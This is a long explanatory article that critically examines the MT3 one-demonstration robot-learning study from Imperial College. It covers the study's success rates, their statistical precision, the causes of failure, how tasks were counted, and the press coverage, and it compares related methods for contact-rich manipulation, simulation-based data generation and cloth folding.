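|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Finds the named object | From images paired with text |
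| PointNet++ encoder | Compares objects by shape and pose | From simulated objects |
| Rotation network | Estimates how far an object has turned | From about 226,000 simulated image pairs |
| Generalised ICP | Refines the estimated movement | No training required |
| Motion planner | Takes the gripper to its starting pose | No training required |

A single demonstration is enough because most of the system does not depend on the task. The rotation network can estimate how far a toaster has turned whether the robot is going to put in bread or wipe the outside, so it does not need to be retrained for each task.

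This arrangement also limits how much MT3 can gain from experience. Its estimates of rotation are no more accurate after a thousand demonstrations than after the first. Practice with mugs doesn't improve how it handles bowls, even if the movements are similar. New recordings help only by giving MT3 more to choose from. But a new recording of a kettle can't make the robot worse at opening drawers, whereas retraining a network on new tasks can make it worse at tasks it learned earlier.

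### What can a user check?

Before the arm moves, a user can check two of MT3's decisions, one of which is its choice of demonstration. If someone asks the robot to open a box with a hinged lid and MT3 retrieves a recording of a box with a lift-off lid, the user can easily see the mistake.

The other is the estimated movement of the object. Dreczkowski and colleagues moved the stored point cloud by T_δ and displayed it on top of the new one. When the estimate is right, the two shapes line up. If the bodies of two kettles overlap but their spouts point in different directions, the user can stop the robot before it tries to pour. Users can't make a comparable check on a behavioural cloning network, because its decisions depend on many weights that people can't readily interpret.

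The recording also shows how the gripper will move during the interaction. Dreczkowski and colleagues say that the robot never departs from the demonstration in this phase. That makes the movement predictable, but it can still be unsafe or fail if the robot performs it in the wrong place.

Because the replay is open-loop, MT3 can't correct a mistake once the movement begins. If the mug slides when a finger touches it, the gripper closes where the mug used to be. Dreczkowski and colleagues note that a robot might detect a failure and try again, but that this is often a poor fix. For example, trying again won't help much if the first attempt knocked over a full glass.

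Part of the difficulty comes from the camera's position. Vitiello and colleagues explained that their Sawyer robot's arm often blocked the head camera's view of the object, so the system couldn't keep estimating the object's pose during the movement. They did not consider this a fundamental limit of trajectory transfer, and argued that with a better-placed camera, the robot could update its estimate as it moved and follow an object that shifted. Folding cloth would still be harder, because cloth changes shape as well as position, and no single T_δ can describe a change in shape.

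## How well did the robot perform the 1,000 tasks?

The robot succeeded 78.25% of the time on seen tasks and 68% of the time on unseen ones, averaged over very different kinds of task. Dreczkowski and colleagues included some tasks that seemed unsuited to open-loop replay, such as folding clothes, to find MT3's limits as well as its average performance.

### What did the test involve?

The robot attempted each task twice. Other objects surrounded the target, but none blocked the recorded movement. Dreczkowski and colleagues did not test MT3 with obstacles, which they expected it to ignore and probably hit. The clutter therefore mainly tested the software that picks out the target in the camera image.

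The unseen tasks cover the same 31 macro skills as the seen ones, though in different proportions:

| Macro skill | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 187 | 15 |
| Insert | 112 | 7 |
| Pick up | 90 | 9 |
| Pour | 89 | 14 |
| Remove | 79 | 8 |
| Wipe | 62 | 3 |
| Open | 42 | 2 |
| Scoop | 40 | 2 |
| Stir | 37 | 4 |
| Close | 31 | 4 |
| Stack, wash, hang, fill, dust | 110 | 11 |
| Fold, iron, press, unfold, reorient, twist | 82 | 7 |
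| Ten others, from turning on a device (7 seen tasks) to swiping a card (1) | 39 | 14 |

Every attempt counts equally towards the average, so the most common macro skills affect it most. The five most common make up 557 of the 1,000 seen tasks, and placing things has 187 times as much weight as swiping a card. With more folding and less placing, the same robot would probably have had a lower average.

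Dreczkowski and colleagues report 534 micro skills. Their published list of seen tasks covers all 1,000 tasks but contains only about 400 micro skills, and they do not explain the difference. More than half of the listed micro skills consist of a single task, such as sharpening a pencil.

### How precise are the success rates?

The success rates would change a little if the researchers ran the whole test again. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off a measured rate could plausibly be. For a rate p measured over n attempts, it is roughly

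p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the seen tasks, p is 0.7825 and n is 2,000, which gives a margin of 1.8 percentage points either way. Dreczkowski and colleagues used a refinement of this formula, the Wilson interval, in their first set of experiments. Here it gives 76 to 80% for seen tasks and 61 to 74% for unseen tasks. The range for unseen tasks is wider because the robot made only a tenth as many attempts at them.

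Both formulas treat the attempts as independent, but the two attempts at a task involve the same object, so they tend to end the same way. A preview of the recordings that the team released, *1000 Robot Manipulation Tasks*, gives an idea of how strong this tendency is. It lists both results for 16 tasks that involve closing something. The robot succeeded twice at six tasks, failed twice at six, and had one success and one failure at four. Half of the 32 attempts succeeded, so if they had been independent, about eight tasks should have had mixed results.

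A second attempt at a task adds less information about how the robot would do on other tasks of this kind if it tends to have the same result as the first. If the two results always matched, the second attempts would add nothing, and the intervals would be based on 1,000 attempts for seen tasks and 100 for unseen ones. They would widen to 76 to 81% for seen tasks and 58 to 76% for unseen ones. Even then, the result for seen tasks would be fairly precise.

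*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that attempts can also be related because they share a set-up or an operator. The Imperial team used the same kind of arm, gripper and camera throughout. A confidence interval cannot show how well MT3 would work with different equipment or in another lab.

Two attempts also reveal very little about any single task. If the robot succeeds at a task half the time, it has a one in four chance of succeeding on both attempts and appearing never to fail. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark that tests robot policies in simulation, estimates that even ten attempts leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way for a task with a success rate near 50%. It recommends at least 100 attempts per task to draw conclusions about individual tasks, which reduces the margin to about 10 points. At that rate, the Imperial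 team would have needed 110,000 attempts instead of 2,200.

The overall success rate does not show how many of the 1,000 tasks the robot managed to do, only that it did at least 783 of them at least once. To reach 1,565 successes, it could have succeeded twice at 565 tasks and once at each of the other 435, in which case trying again after a failure would often work. It could also have succeeded twice at 782 tasks, once at one task, and never at the remaining 217, in which case it would be reliable at most tasks and unable to do the rest.

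Comparisons between macro skills also need caution. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent attempts at each skill. Of the 31 macro skills, only placing had that many, with 374 attempts at seen tasks. Inserting had 224 and picking up had 180, while the ten skills with the fewest attempts had 14 or fewer each. Large differences between common macro skills can still be informative, but small ones may be due to chance.

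### Which tasks went well?

Dreczkowski and colleagues report success rates above 80% for tasks that tolerate small errors in position and angle, such as wiping, stirring, placing and grasping. For example, a spoon can still stir a mug of coffee if it is a centimetre away from its position in the demonstration, and a plate can land slightly off the middle of a coaster. MT3 cannot correct such errors once the recorded movement begins, but it rarely needs to in these tasks.

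If grasping corresponds to the "pick up" tasks, these four groups account for 376 of the 1,000 seen tasks. If the robot had succeeded in exactly 80% of its attempts at them, it would have averaged 77% on the rest, or 71% if it had succeeded in 90%. It must therefore have done well on many of the other tasks too.

Closing a drawer also requires little precision, because a push almost anywhere on the front will do. In the preview of *1000 Robot Manipulation Tasks*, the robot closed each of three drawers twice. It succeeded in only 5 of 12 attempts with six envelopes, which bend when the gripper pushes on them. At least two of the six were new to the robot, because the team had demonstrated only four. The samples are tiny, and new objects account for part of the difference, but the results fit the same pattern.

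The robot had trouble with tasks that require millimetre precision, such as inserting a plug into a socket or hanging up small keys. Few of the thousand tasks are of this kind. Of the 112 insertions, 41 involved putting shorts into a washing machine, a plate or bowl into a microwave, or a teabag into a mug, all of which leave plenty of room. Only one involved a plug, one a USB connector and one a coin. The average for all insertions would therefore be a poor guide to how well the robot would assemble electronics, for example.

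Even a task that tolerates small errors can fail if MT3's estimate of the object's orientation is badly wrong. Dreczkowski and colleagues found that MT3 sometimes failed to detect a kettle's spout, which is small compared with the body, and estimated the kettle's orientation 180 degrees wrong. The gripper then reached for the handle on the wrong side. Eight of the 90 picking-up tasks involved picking up a kettle, so this problem affected a group of tasks that the robot usually did well.

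Soft objects caused a different problem, because the right movement depends on properties the camera cannot detect. To put a book into a backpack, for instance, the robot had to lift the flap with the book. Two backpacks can look alike while one has a much stiffer flap, so a movement that opens one may crumple the other. Unlike a person, the robot could not feel the resistance and adjust. Dreczkowski and colleagues report that it often failed at this task.

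Folding fabric also requires continuous adjustment, but it accounts for only 16 of the seen tasks, or 32 attempts. Failures in those attempts could have lowered the overall success rate by at most 1.6 percentage points.

According to Dreczkowski and colleagues, MT3 cannot do some kinds of manipulation, such as turning an object by pressing against it or pushing one in several steps. Both require the robot to respond to how the object moves. The thousand tasks include little of this. The five pushing tasks involve shelves and trays, and those labelled "reorient" involve taps, knobs, handles and a lamp. The success rates therefore measure how MT3 handles single movements that a person can record in advance, and provide little evidence about manipulation that depends on constant feedback.

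### How much harder were new objects?

The success rate was 10 percentage points lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 17 points, mainly because the robot made only 200 attempts at unseen tasks.

Some of the difference may also come from the choice of tasks. Pouring made up 14% of the unseen tasks but only 9% of the seen ones, and the ten smallest macro skills made up 14% of the unseen tasks but only 4% of the seen ones. All four unseen closing tasks involved envelopes, compared with 4 of the 31 seen closing tasks. But the unseen set had proportionally fewer insertions, some of which were among the hardest tasks. The researchers would have had to compare the same micro skills in the same proportions to isolate the effect of new objects.

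The results for individual macro skills are even less certain. Thirteen of the 31 had only one unseen task, so the robot's success rate on new objects for those skills had to be 0, 50 or 100%. Dreczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the small numbers made the gap in success rates between seen and unseen tasks vary more across macro skills.

The researchers found that the skills of wiping, placing and grasping mugs carried over to new objects because the movement was much the same from one object to the next.

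Pouring was harder to transfer because a kettle's spout has to line up with the rim of the container below it, and a new container may need a slightly different movement.

The robot failed to swipe a card because the slot was in a different place on the new cash register. MT3 matched the overall shapes of the two registers correctly, but this was not enough to locate the slot. The data here are very limited, since there was only one unseen swiping task and the robot attempted it twice.

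The other methods that Dreczkowski and colleagues tested in the first set of experiments also had difficulty with small features. Every method, including those that used behavioural cloning, did better when the movement depended on an object's overall shape, as in placing spoons on new spoon holders, than when success depended on a small part. The behavioural cloning networks had too few demonstrations to learn which part mattered.

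Soft objects also caused problems for all the methods in these experiments, but changes in lighting and surface appearance had little effect on any method.

### Why did the other attempts fail?

The robot failed in 435 of its attempts at seen tasks. An expert examined these failures and judged whether the software had picked out the right object, retrieved the right demonstration and estimated the object's pose correctly, and whether the robot had carried out the movement properly. Dreczkowski and colleagues give the results as percentages, from which the approximate numbers of attempts follow:

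| Cause | Share of failures | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pose estimation | 23.9% | 104 |
| Retrieval | 22.3% | 97 |
| Segmentation (picking out the object) | 19.5% | 85 |
| Remaining failures, with an object in the gripper | 20.2% | 88 |
| Remaining failures, other | 8.8% | 38 |
| Not accounted for in the text | 5.3% | 23 |

According to the paper's text, the remaining failures make up 29% of all failures, including the 20.2% from tasks with an object in the gripper. With the first three causes, this adds up to 94.7%, so about 23 failures have no stated cause.

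By Dreczkowski and colleagues' figures, pose estimation caused slightly more failures than retrieval, which they call the primary challenge. The difference is about seven attempts, which is too small to show that either is the greater problem.

Pose estimation tended to fail when an asymmetrical object had moved or turned so much since the demonstration that the camera saw a different side of it. This happened even though the researchers never turned an object by more than 45 degrees.

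Retrieval failed most often when something partly hid the object, or when two objects differed only in a small part. For more than 200 of the seen tasks, the robot had only one recording of the micro skill, so it had no other recording to confuse it with. The 97 retrieval failures must therefore have come mainly from the other tasks, where the robot had to choose between recordings of several similar objects. A user who taught the robot many versions of the same skill might see more of these failures.

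Segmentation had trouble with transparent objects and cluttered scenes. Errors at this stage can cause errors in later ones. If the software mistakes a neighbouring bowl for part of a glass, the robot may retrieve an unsuitable demonstration and estimate the pose incorrectly.

The failures with an object in the gripper occurred because the robot held the object differently than in the demonstration. Judging by their names, about two-thirds of the seen tasks require the robot to hold something, so an inconsistent grip can affect most of them.

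About two-thirds of the failures came from segmentation, retrieval or pose estimation, all of which happen before the robot starts to repeat the recorded movement. But the categories overlap, so this breakdown may understate the weakness of open-loop replay. Some of the failures attributed to pose estimation also depended on the lack of feedback, because a robot that watched what it was doing might have detected a small error in the estimated pose and corrected it.

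The percentages also depend on how the expert classified each failure. The expert appears to have assigned each failure a single cause, but an attempt can fail for several reasons at once. For example, if MT3 retrieves a recording of a slightly different kettle, the pose also becomes harder to estimate. Dreczkowski and colleagues do not report whether a second evaluator would have agreed with these classifications.

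Since the expert looked only at failures, the figures also don't show how often each component made a mistake. MT3 may have retrieved the wrong demonstration many more than 97 times, but succeeded in the other cases because the movement happened to suit the object. The analysis doesn't cover the 64 failures on unseen tasks, which probably had a different mix of causes, since even the best demonstration available for a new object shows a different object.

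### Can others check the results?

The team released its recordings as *1000 Robot Manipulation Tasks* on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and AI models. According to the dataset's description, it includes both successes and failures and contains most but not all of the attempts, and the team is uploading the data in stages because of its size. Anyone may use, copy and modify the recordings under the MIT licence.

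Each attempt by the robot has its own folder, which contains colour and depth images from the robot's head camera, the position and speed of the gripper and each joint, and a record of when the gripper was open. Two text files give the name of the task and whether the robot succeeded. These recordings are separate from the thousand demonstrations the robot learned from.

The dataset is missing some attempts, so researchers cannot use it to reproduce the overall success rate of 78.25% exactly. But for the tasks with both attempts available, they can count how often the robot succeeded twice, once or not at all. Unlike the overall success rate, these counts would show how far the failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

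The images also let others judge what counted as a success, which the paper does not define for each task. For some tasks this is not obvious. For example, pouring most of the coffee into a mug but spilling the rest could arguably count as either a success or a failure.

Unclear standards are a wider problem in research on robot manipulation. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands. Of these, 98 stated a criterion for success, but no two used the same one, and only 70 stated how many trials a success rate was based on. Dreczkowski and colleagues clearly state the number of attempts, and their recordings partly make up for the missing success criteria.

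The causes of failure are harder to check because the files listed in *1000 Robot Manipulation Tasks* do not include the demonstration MT3 retrieved, its outline of the object, or the movement it estimated. A viewer might see the gripper miss a mug but would have to rerun the software to find out which step went wrong.

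## What does "1,000 tasks in a day" leave out?

The phrase "1,000 tasks in a day" comes from the study's title. It is accurate by Dreczkowski and colleagues' definitions, but it suggests a more versatile robot than the one they tested.

### How different are the tasks?

One in twenty of the 1,000 tasks involves shorts. Folding ten pairs counts as ten tasks, as does ironing ten pairs or unfolding ten. The others are putting shorts into a washing machine (11 tasks), placing them in a basket (7) and taking them out of a washing machine (2).

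Many other tasks differ only in the object. In the published list, 27 micro skills have 9 to 11 tasks each and together account for 259 of the 1,000 tasks.

Counting movements instead of objects gives a lower number, but even the 534 micro skills overlap. Dreczkowski and colleagues count placing an apple, a banana, a lemon, an orange and a peach in a bowl as five micro skills, and placing seven different items next to a desk organiser as seven. The movements in each group are probably very similar.

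The 31 macro skills are too broad to show how many distinct movements the robot learned. "Place" includes both putting a block on a Jenga tower and putting paper in a bin, which require very different degrees of care. The number of distinct movements is probably between 31 and 534, depending on how different two movements must be to count separately.

It makes some sense to count each object as a separate task, since a new object can require a different movement and the robot did worse with objects that nobody had demonstrated. But it still succeeded in 68% of those attempts, and the better a robot handles new objects, the less sense it makes to call each one a new task. If it can fold shorts it has never seen, ten recordings of folding shorts look more like ten examples of one task.

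The thousand are also the tasks that people taught, whether or not the robot could then do them.

### How does this compare with RT-1's 744 tasks?

Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of a task "remains inconsistent in the literature". Their rule of counting every distinct instruction can quickly produce large numbers. RT-1 has 337 instructions to move one object near another. Nineteen objects would be enough to produce them all, because moving a can near an apple counts separately from moving the apple near the can (19 × 18 = 342). The Imperial list contains similar combinations, including nine tasks for wiping sinks, three each with a towel, a sponge and a dish mop.

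| | Imperial study | RT-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported tasks | 1,000 | 744 |
| What counts as one task | A micro skill with one particular object | A distinct instruction |
| Broad types of action | 31 macro skills | 8 skills, plus 9 other instructions |
| Tasks in the three largest groups | 389 (39%) | 629 (85%) |
| Taught tasks that the researchers tested | All 1,000, twice each | At most 142 |

The last row has to be calculated. Brohan and colleagues say they tested more than 200 of the tasks RT-1 had seen in training, but they can have tested at most 142 different instructions, because they must have repeated some. Their total includes 35 tests of knocking objects over and 35 of placing them upright, skills with only eight instructions each, and 18 tests of opening and closing drawers, which has only six.

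By these measures, the Imperial tasks were more varied, and the researchers tested them more completely. But many of RT-1's instructions required more of the robot. For example, 162 of them were to pick an object out of a container and place it on the counter, which Dreczkowski and colleagues would count as two tasks. Moving one object near another also normally involves picking it up and putting it down, whereas the Imperial robot started its placing tasks with the object already in its gripper.

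For a fair comparison, both teams would have to split long instructions the same way and agree on when a new object makes a new task. Their robots would also have to start from the same point, with the object either in the gripper or on the table. The teams would need a common standard of success, such as completing a task in at least eight of ten attempts.

### What took a day?

The "day" refers to the 17 hours that people spent giving demonstrations. Someone working eight hours a day would need slightly more than two days to give them.

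This total does not include the 2,200 test attempts. If each attempt took one minute, including the time to rearrange the objects, testing would have taken almost 37 hours. The total also leaves out the demonstrations for the first set of experiments and the earlier training of the networks that find, compare and align objects.

It is reasonable to leave out the tests, because the robot did not learn from them. The earlier training can also be left out when estimating how long a new task takes, since MT3 uses the same networks for every task. But the one-day figure would be misleading as an estimate of what it takes to build such a robot from scratch.

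In the lab's early experiments, Dina reports, a robot needed about 30 minutes of extra data collection after each demonstration. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would have taken another 500 hours. MT3 does not need this extra data collection.

Teaching time still grows in proportion to the number of tasks, because MT3 does not need less teaching per task as it gains experience. At the same pace, 10,000 tasks would take 170 hours.

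### What does "one demonstration" mean?

Each of the thousand tasks had exactly one demonstration, but the robot could often choose from several recordings of the same skill. For example, it had ten recordings of folding shorts.

The robot also relied on information beyond the demonstrations. Johns told Koetsier that the team had used "a lot of simulation data as part of the robot's brain".

This fits the way researchers use "one-shot". Vitiello and colleagues set three conditions for their earlier version of the method: a single demonstration, no further data collection, and no prior knowledge of the task or object. A network trained on thousands of other objects can meet these conditions, as long as nobody gives it a model of the object it is about to pick up.

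"One demonstration" therefore describes what a user has to provide for a new task. The system also needed data from earlier training, so the robot did not learn to pick up a mug from one minute of experience alone. That does not make the achievement less real, since people who learn from a single example also draw on years of handling objects.

### Under what conditions did the robot perform the tasks?

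A task such as "iron shorts" covers only one part of the household chore. The robot starts with the iron in its gripper and moves it over the shorts along a recorded path. Unfolding the shorts, picking up the iron and filling it with water are separate tasks on the list.

Making tea also takes several tasks. Dreczkowski and colleagues divided it into four in their instructions to the language model Grok 3: picking up a teabag, putting it in a mug, picking up a kettle and pouring.

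Other conditions also made the tasks easier. The method assumed that held objects sat in the gripper as they had in the demonstration, that nothing blocked the recorded path, and that the target stayed still until the robot reached it. No task required two hands, and the movement had to depend on the position of only one target object. Laying a ruler across two blocks that could move independently, for instance, would not qualify.

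The objects must stay still, which is a common requirement in current research. Johns told Koetsier that robotics researchers were trying to deal with static objects first, and that he would leave catching or handling moving ones "for another year or so".

Dreczkowski and colleagues argue that single interactions cover most common manipulation tasks, from grasping to insertion and using tools. This fairly describes the movements involved, but making a cup of tea requires all the steps to work in sequence. Even if planning software chained them together, we could not tell how often the robot would make the tea from its success rate for pouring alone.

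### What did the press tell readers?

TechRadar in December 2025 and Fox News in January 2026 both presented the study as a major advance. TechRadar's *A robot just learned 1,000 tasks in a single day* correctly reported that each task had one demonstration and that the study used a real robot arm. Knutsson, writing for Fox News, added that the researchers had run thousands of real-world tests and that the 24 hours referred to human demonstration time. He also cautioned readers not to expect a humanoid helper in their homes tomorrow.

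Neither article gave a success rate, so readers could not tell that the robot failed in more than one in five attempts at tasks it had been shown. They also did not mention that each task was a single interaction, that held objects had to be in a particular pose, or that the recorded path had to be clear.

TechRadar correctly said the tasks were "Not 1,000 variations of the same movement". Fox News went further and called them "not small variations of the same movement", which is wrong for many of the tasks, including folding each of ten pairs of shorts.

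Both articles also misdescribed how the robot learned. They said it reused knowledge from earlier tasks to learn new ones, and Koetsier made a similar claim in *Yann LeCun Got $1 Billion For World Model AI*. MT3 can use a recording for a similar object, but Dreczkowski and colleagues say retrieval methods "prevent knowledge sharing across demonstrations and tasks", which they list as a disadvantage compared with training a single network.

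MT3 stores and repeats the whole interaction, although TechRadar and Fox News contrasted the method with memorising entire movements. It partly repeats and partly adapts, but Fox News described the advance as the difference between "a machine that repeats and one that adapts".

Some of these claims spread from one outlet to another. Lomberg's trade-press article cites TechRadar, and the Fox News article closely follows the structure and some of the wording of TechRadar's article.

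The study's abstract gives the number of tasks, the demonstration time and the number of test attempts, but no success rate. It mentions MT3's limitations without naming any. A reporter who relied on the title and abstract would have missed the most important qualifications.

Dreczkowski and colleagues provide the missing details in their paper. They define a task at the start of their results, list how many tasks belong to each micro skill, and devote a section to the study's limitations and scope. They also conclude that training a single network is likely to be better when data is plentiful. TechRadar, by contrast, told readers that the work "fixes a problem that's held robotics back for decades".

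## Can the failures be repaired without more demonstrations?

Researchers have found ways around most of MT3's weaknesses, but usually by giving up one of its advantages. MT3 needs only one demonstration per task, learns a new task without training, and lets a user check its main decisions before the arm moves.

Two of the faults may be fixable without a new method, and neither fix would require more demonstrations. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect errors in picking out objects to become less common as segmentation models improve. They also say that existing techniques could correct for differences in how an object sits in the gripper, which caused about a fifth of the failures. The other problems come from replaying a single recording without feedback, and are harder to fix.

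### Correcting the movement during contact

If a key catches on the edge of a lock, MT3 continues the recorded movement anyway. In *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Li and Brock (2026) avoid this by having the robot learn a sequence of contacts instead of an exact path. To open a drawer, for example, the robot grips the handle, pulls in whichever direction the drawer slides and stops when the drawer will go no further, so it doesn't need to know the drawer's length in advance.

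A person first guides the arm through the task while a sensor on the wrist measures forces. Software splits the recording into phases, using changes in the gripper, force and speed. It then classifies each phase as moving freely, sliding over a surface, moving along a straight track or turning around an axis.

One recording can be ambiguous, because a hand moving in a straight line could be following a groove or sliding across a flat surface. To find out which, the robot repeats the demonstration and pushes sideways partway through; resistance indicates a groove.

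During an attempt, the robot keeps updating its estimate of which way an object can move. For a straight movement, the software stores many possible directions and picks one, and the robot pushes gently that way. If the gripper moves more than three millimetres, the software favours directions close to the one it actually moved in. Otherwise, it tries a wider range of directions. The phase ends when the contact changes, for instance when a part passes a pin.

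Li and Brock tested this on three puzzles in which the robot had to insert a part into a board and turn it past internal pins. They demonstrated only the orange puzzle. The green and blue ones required different rotations. Each method had ten attempts per puzzle:

| Method | Demonstrations | Orange puzzle solved | Green puzzle solved | Blue puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Brock's method | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
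| Trajectory transfer | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| ACT (behavioural cloning) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion Policy (behavioural cloning) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trajectory transfer result is relevant to MT3, which extends that method, but does not test MT3 directly. Li and Brock's version aligned the view from a wrist camera instead of comparing point clouds, and it had only one recording, so there was nothing to retrieve. It got the part into the top of the green board seven times and the blue board eight times, then failed because it repeated the orange puzzle's rotations. It would probably have done better with a demonstration of each puzzle, just as the Imperial team gave a demonstration of each of its thousand tasks.

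Feedback also helped with objects that the robot had already seen. The robot could not get a key into a door lock by only replaying its approach, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts once it also corrected its position using the camera and searched for the keyhole in a spiral. In another test, Li and Brock deliberately shifted the robot's estimate of the axis for tightening a coffee machine's filter holder by 10 centimetres and tilted it by 20 degrees. The robot still succeeded in nine of ten attempts with feedback, but it failed every time when it followed a fixed path.

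The method succeeded more than 90% of the time across seven kinds of task, but some of these results required further help from a person. With a second, taller lock, the robot failed all 20 attempts at first. It succeeded 15 times out of 20 after one correction, and all 20 times after another that showed it how to wiggle the key. Each of four latches also needed its own demonstration of the grasp.

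Li and Brock put textured stickers on objects to help the camera, fastened the locks and boards in place, and adjusted the force limits for different objects. Their method can't yet handle soft materials, or tasks such as drawing, where the shape of the path is the goal.

The method keeps much of what makes MT3 easy to inspect, because a user can read the sequence of contacts and see which one failed. It also doesn't require training a neural network. But the robot must explore before it can perform a new task, and one demonstration is not always enough.

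*Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026) trains a policy in advance, then gives it one demonstration with the new object. The policy succeeded in 78.7% of attempts at wiping, rotating and insertion tasks with nine objects it had not been trained on, compared with 65.7% for the best alternative tested. Insertion remained difficult, with success rates of 83%, 67% and 33% for the three objects. The policy doesn't need retraining for each object, but a user cannot easily check how the network produces its movements.

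### Turning one demonstration into many

A behavioural cloning network can respond to what the camera sees, but it normally needs many demonstrations, which researchers can generate in simulation. Given one demonstration of putting a sponge on a tray, for example, software can place a virtual sponge and tray in hundreds of arrangements and have a simulated robot attempt the task in each. The successful attempts become the training set.

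Heppert, Nguyen and Valada (2026), in *Scaling Single Human Demonstrations for Imitation Learning using Generative Foundational Models*, developed Real2Gen, which starts with a depth-camera recording of a person doing the task by hand. Software picks out the objects and tracks how the main one moves. A generative model then turns a picture of each object into 3D models, and another program matches these to the recording to find each object's size and which way up it is.

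The simulated robot picks up the object, and a motion planner carries out the task. If the task involves a second object, such as a tray, the planner aims for the centre of that object instead of following the person's path. For such tasks, the recording mainly supplies the objects and the goal, so this approach would not capture a movement that has to follow a particular path.

For each of three tasks, Heppert and colleagues generated 800 successful demonstrations with five 3D models and used them to train a network. In simulation, the network succeeded 37.5% of the time with objects it had not seen, compared with 10.9% for DITTO, an earlier method that transfers a person's demonstration directly to the new scene. The reported improvement of 26.6% is the difference in percentage points. DITTO was at a disadvantage because it was designed to work with the same object as in the demonstration.

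More demonstrations would probably not have helped much. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 600 to 800 raised the success rate by only 1.1 points, while increasing the number of 3D models from three to five raised it by 5.2.

On a real robot, the network put the sponge on the tray in 64% of attempts with easy layouts and 30% with hard ones. It put a cola can on a tray in 21% of attempts and stood a paper roll upright in 24%. The gripper often missed the sponge by a few centimetres because the depth camera was inaccurate at close range, and closed-loop control can't correct an error that the camera doesn't measure.

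*OneDemo* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the original movement. A language model proposes how to divide a successful simulated demonstration into stages, each tied to an object. The system then learns by trial and error when each stage should end and how to adjust the path, and it is rewarded only for completing the whole task.

For a recorded gripper pose Tₜ, the adjusted pose is

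T′ₜ = A × ΔT × A⁻¹ × B × Tₜ

where B shifts the path by the distance the object has moved, A is the object's current pose and ΔT is the learned correction. If no correction is needed, A and A⁻¹ cancel out, and the path simply moves with the object. Placing ΔT between them makes the correction relative to the object, so that a five-degree rotation turns the path around the object instead of around the robot's base. MT3 also transforms a recording to fit a new scene, but it calculates one transformation from point clouds, whereas OneDemo learns a separate correction for each stage.

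Qian and colleagues first used the adjusted recordings without training a second network on them. This succeeded 92.7% of the time on average across 15 simulated tasks. Shifting the path without learning anything gave 67.3%, and learning only when to move to the next stage gave 89.7%, so most of the improvement came from timing. The system did worst at pulling an object with a stick (56.8%) and at a football task (75.2%), both of which benefit from continual correction.

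They then built a training set of 1,000 successful adjusted recordings for each of nine two-armed tasks, including threading and pouring. Networks that chose actions from camera images succeeded 99.6% of the time after training on these recordings. The same type of network succeeded 76.3% of the time when trained on an equally large dataset from DexMimicGen, an earlier data-generation method. Both figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best result from periodic tests during training.

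All of OneDemo's results come from simulation, where the software has each object's exact position. The objects varied in position but not in shape. The results show that one recording can supply enough data for a reliable closed-loop policy under these conditions, but not how well that policy would work on a real robot.

A third method, *ReGIL* (2026), also combines one demonstration with practice in simulation. It had a higher final success rate than behavioural cloning from the demonstration alone on most of the simulated tasks tested.

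All three methods still need only a single demonstration. But each new task requires simulation and training, which produce a network that a user can't inspect as easily as a recording. Real2Gen also required a person to check that the generated 3D models matched the recording.

### Folding clothes

Folding clothes requires continuous correction, which MT3 lacks. *Instant-Fold* (Wang, Qian and Johns, 2026), from the lab that developed MT3, presents a network trained to fold clothes. A person folds a garment once by hand, and the network receives three or four images of the main stages. It then directs two robot arms to fold another garment the same way.

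Wang and colleagues trained the network entirely in simulation. They generated about 80,000 folding sequences with 360 virtual tops and 19 ways of folding, and used eight of these ways to train the main version. They first taught part of the network to recognise the same patch of fabric after it moved or folded, so that it can match a sleeve in the demonstration to a sleeve lying in a different position.

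During an attempt, the network predicts eight short movements. The robot carries out four of them, then takes another picture and makes new predictions, so unlike MT3, it can respond if the fabric slides or bunches up.

In simulation, the network succeeded 69.8% of the time with folding methods it had been trained on and 58.3% of the time with three new ones. A version that received written instructions instead of a demonstration succeeded only 28.7% of the time with the new methods. A few pictures can show more precisely than a short description where each part of a garment should go.

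With eight real garments that were new to the network, the robots succeeded in 39 of 64 attempts, or 60.9%, compared with 29.7% for the best of three earlier methods. They succeeded in six of eight attempts with each of five garments, but in only one of eight with a stiff garment, partly because its edges stuck out instead of hanging down as they did in simulation.

These real-world figures cover only one way of folding. Wang and colleagues show others in videos but don't report success rates for them. All the garments were tops and started out reasonably flat, so the results don't show whether the system could fold a towel, or the shorts used in ten of the Imperial robot's folding tasks.

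Instant-Fold needs one demonstration and no further training to fold a top in a new way. Because it corrects its movements continuously, the user can no longer check a complete planned movement in advance.

### Finding a strategy for a new situation

MT3 has to follow one recorded demonstration, even if combining parts of two would work best. In *Encore*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give several demonstrations to a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs. The agent studies the gripper's full path and images from the moments when it opened, closed or changed direction. It then writes, tests and revises a program for the robot.

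The finished program runs without help from the agent. It measures the scene itself, so it can adjust to a new layout and check whether a grasp worked.

In one simulated task, the robot had to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet, but the demonstrations showed the middle drawer. The gripper could not fit around the lower handle. The agent discovered from the recordings that the demonstrator had tilted the gripper and pressed down while pulling. Its program used the same movement on the bottom drawer and succeeded in all 50 attempts. Another agent, which had no demonstrations, tried 33 versions of its program, decided that the robot could not grip the handle, and scored zero. An agent with only one demonstration also scored zero.

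Demonstrations did not always help. When the task was to put a plate on top of the cabinet, the agent with demonstrations gave up after 11 versions and scored zero, while the one without them kept trying and eventually succeeded in all 50 attempts.

Across 60 variations of simulated tasks, the final success rates were similar:

| Demonstrations per recorded task | Successes in 3,000 attempts | Success rate |
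|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,889 | 96.3% |
| 1 | 2,791 | 93.0% |
| None | 2,846 | 94.9% |

Demonstrations mainly helped the agent succeed sooner. With three demonstrations, its first program worked at least once in 29 of the 60 variations, compared with one of the 60 without demonstrations. Given enough attempts, the agent could usually find a strategy by itself.

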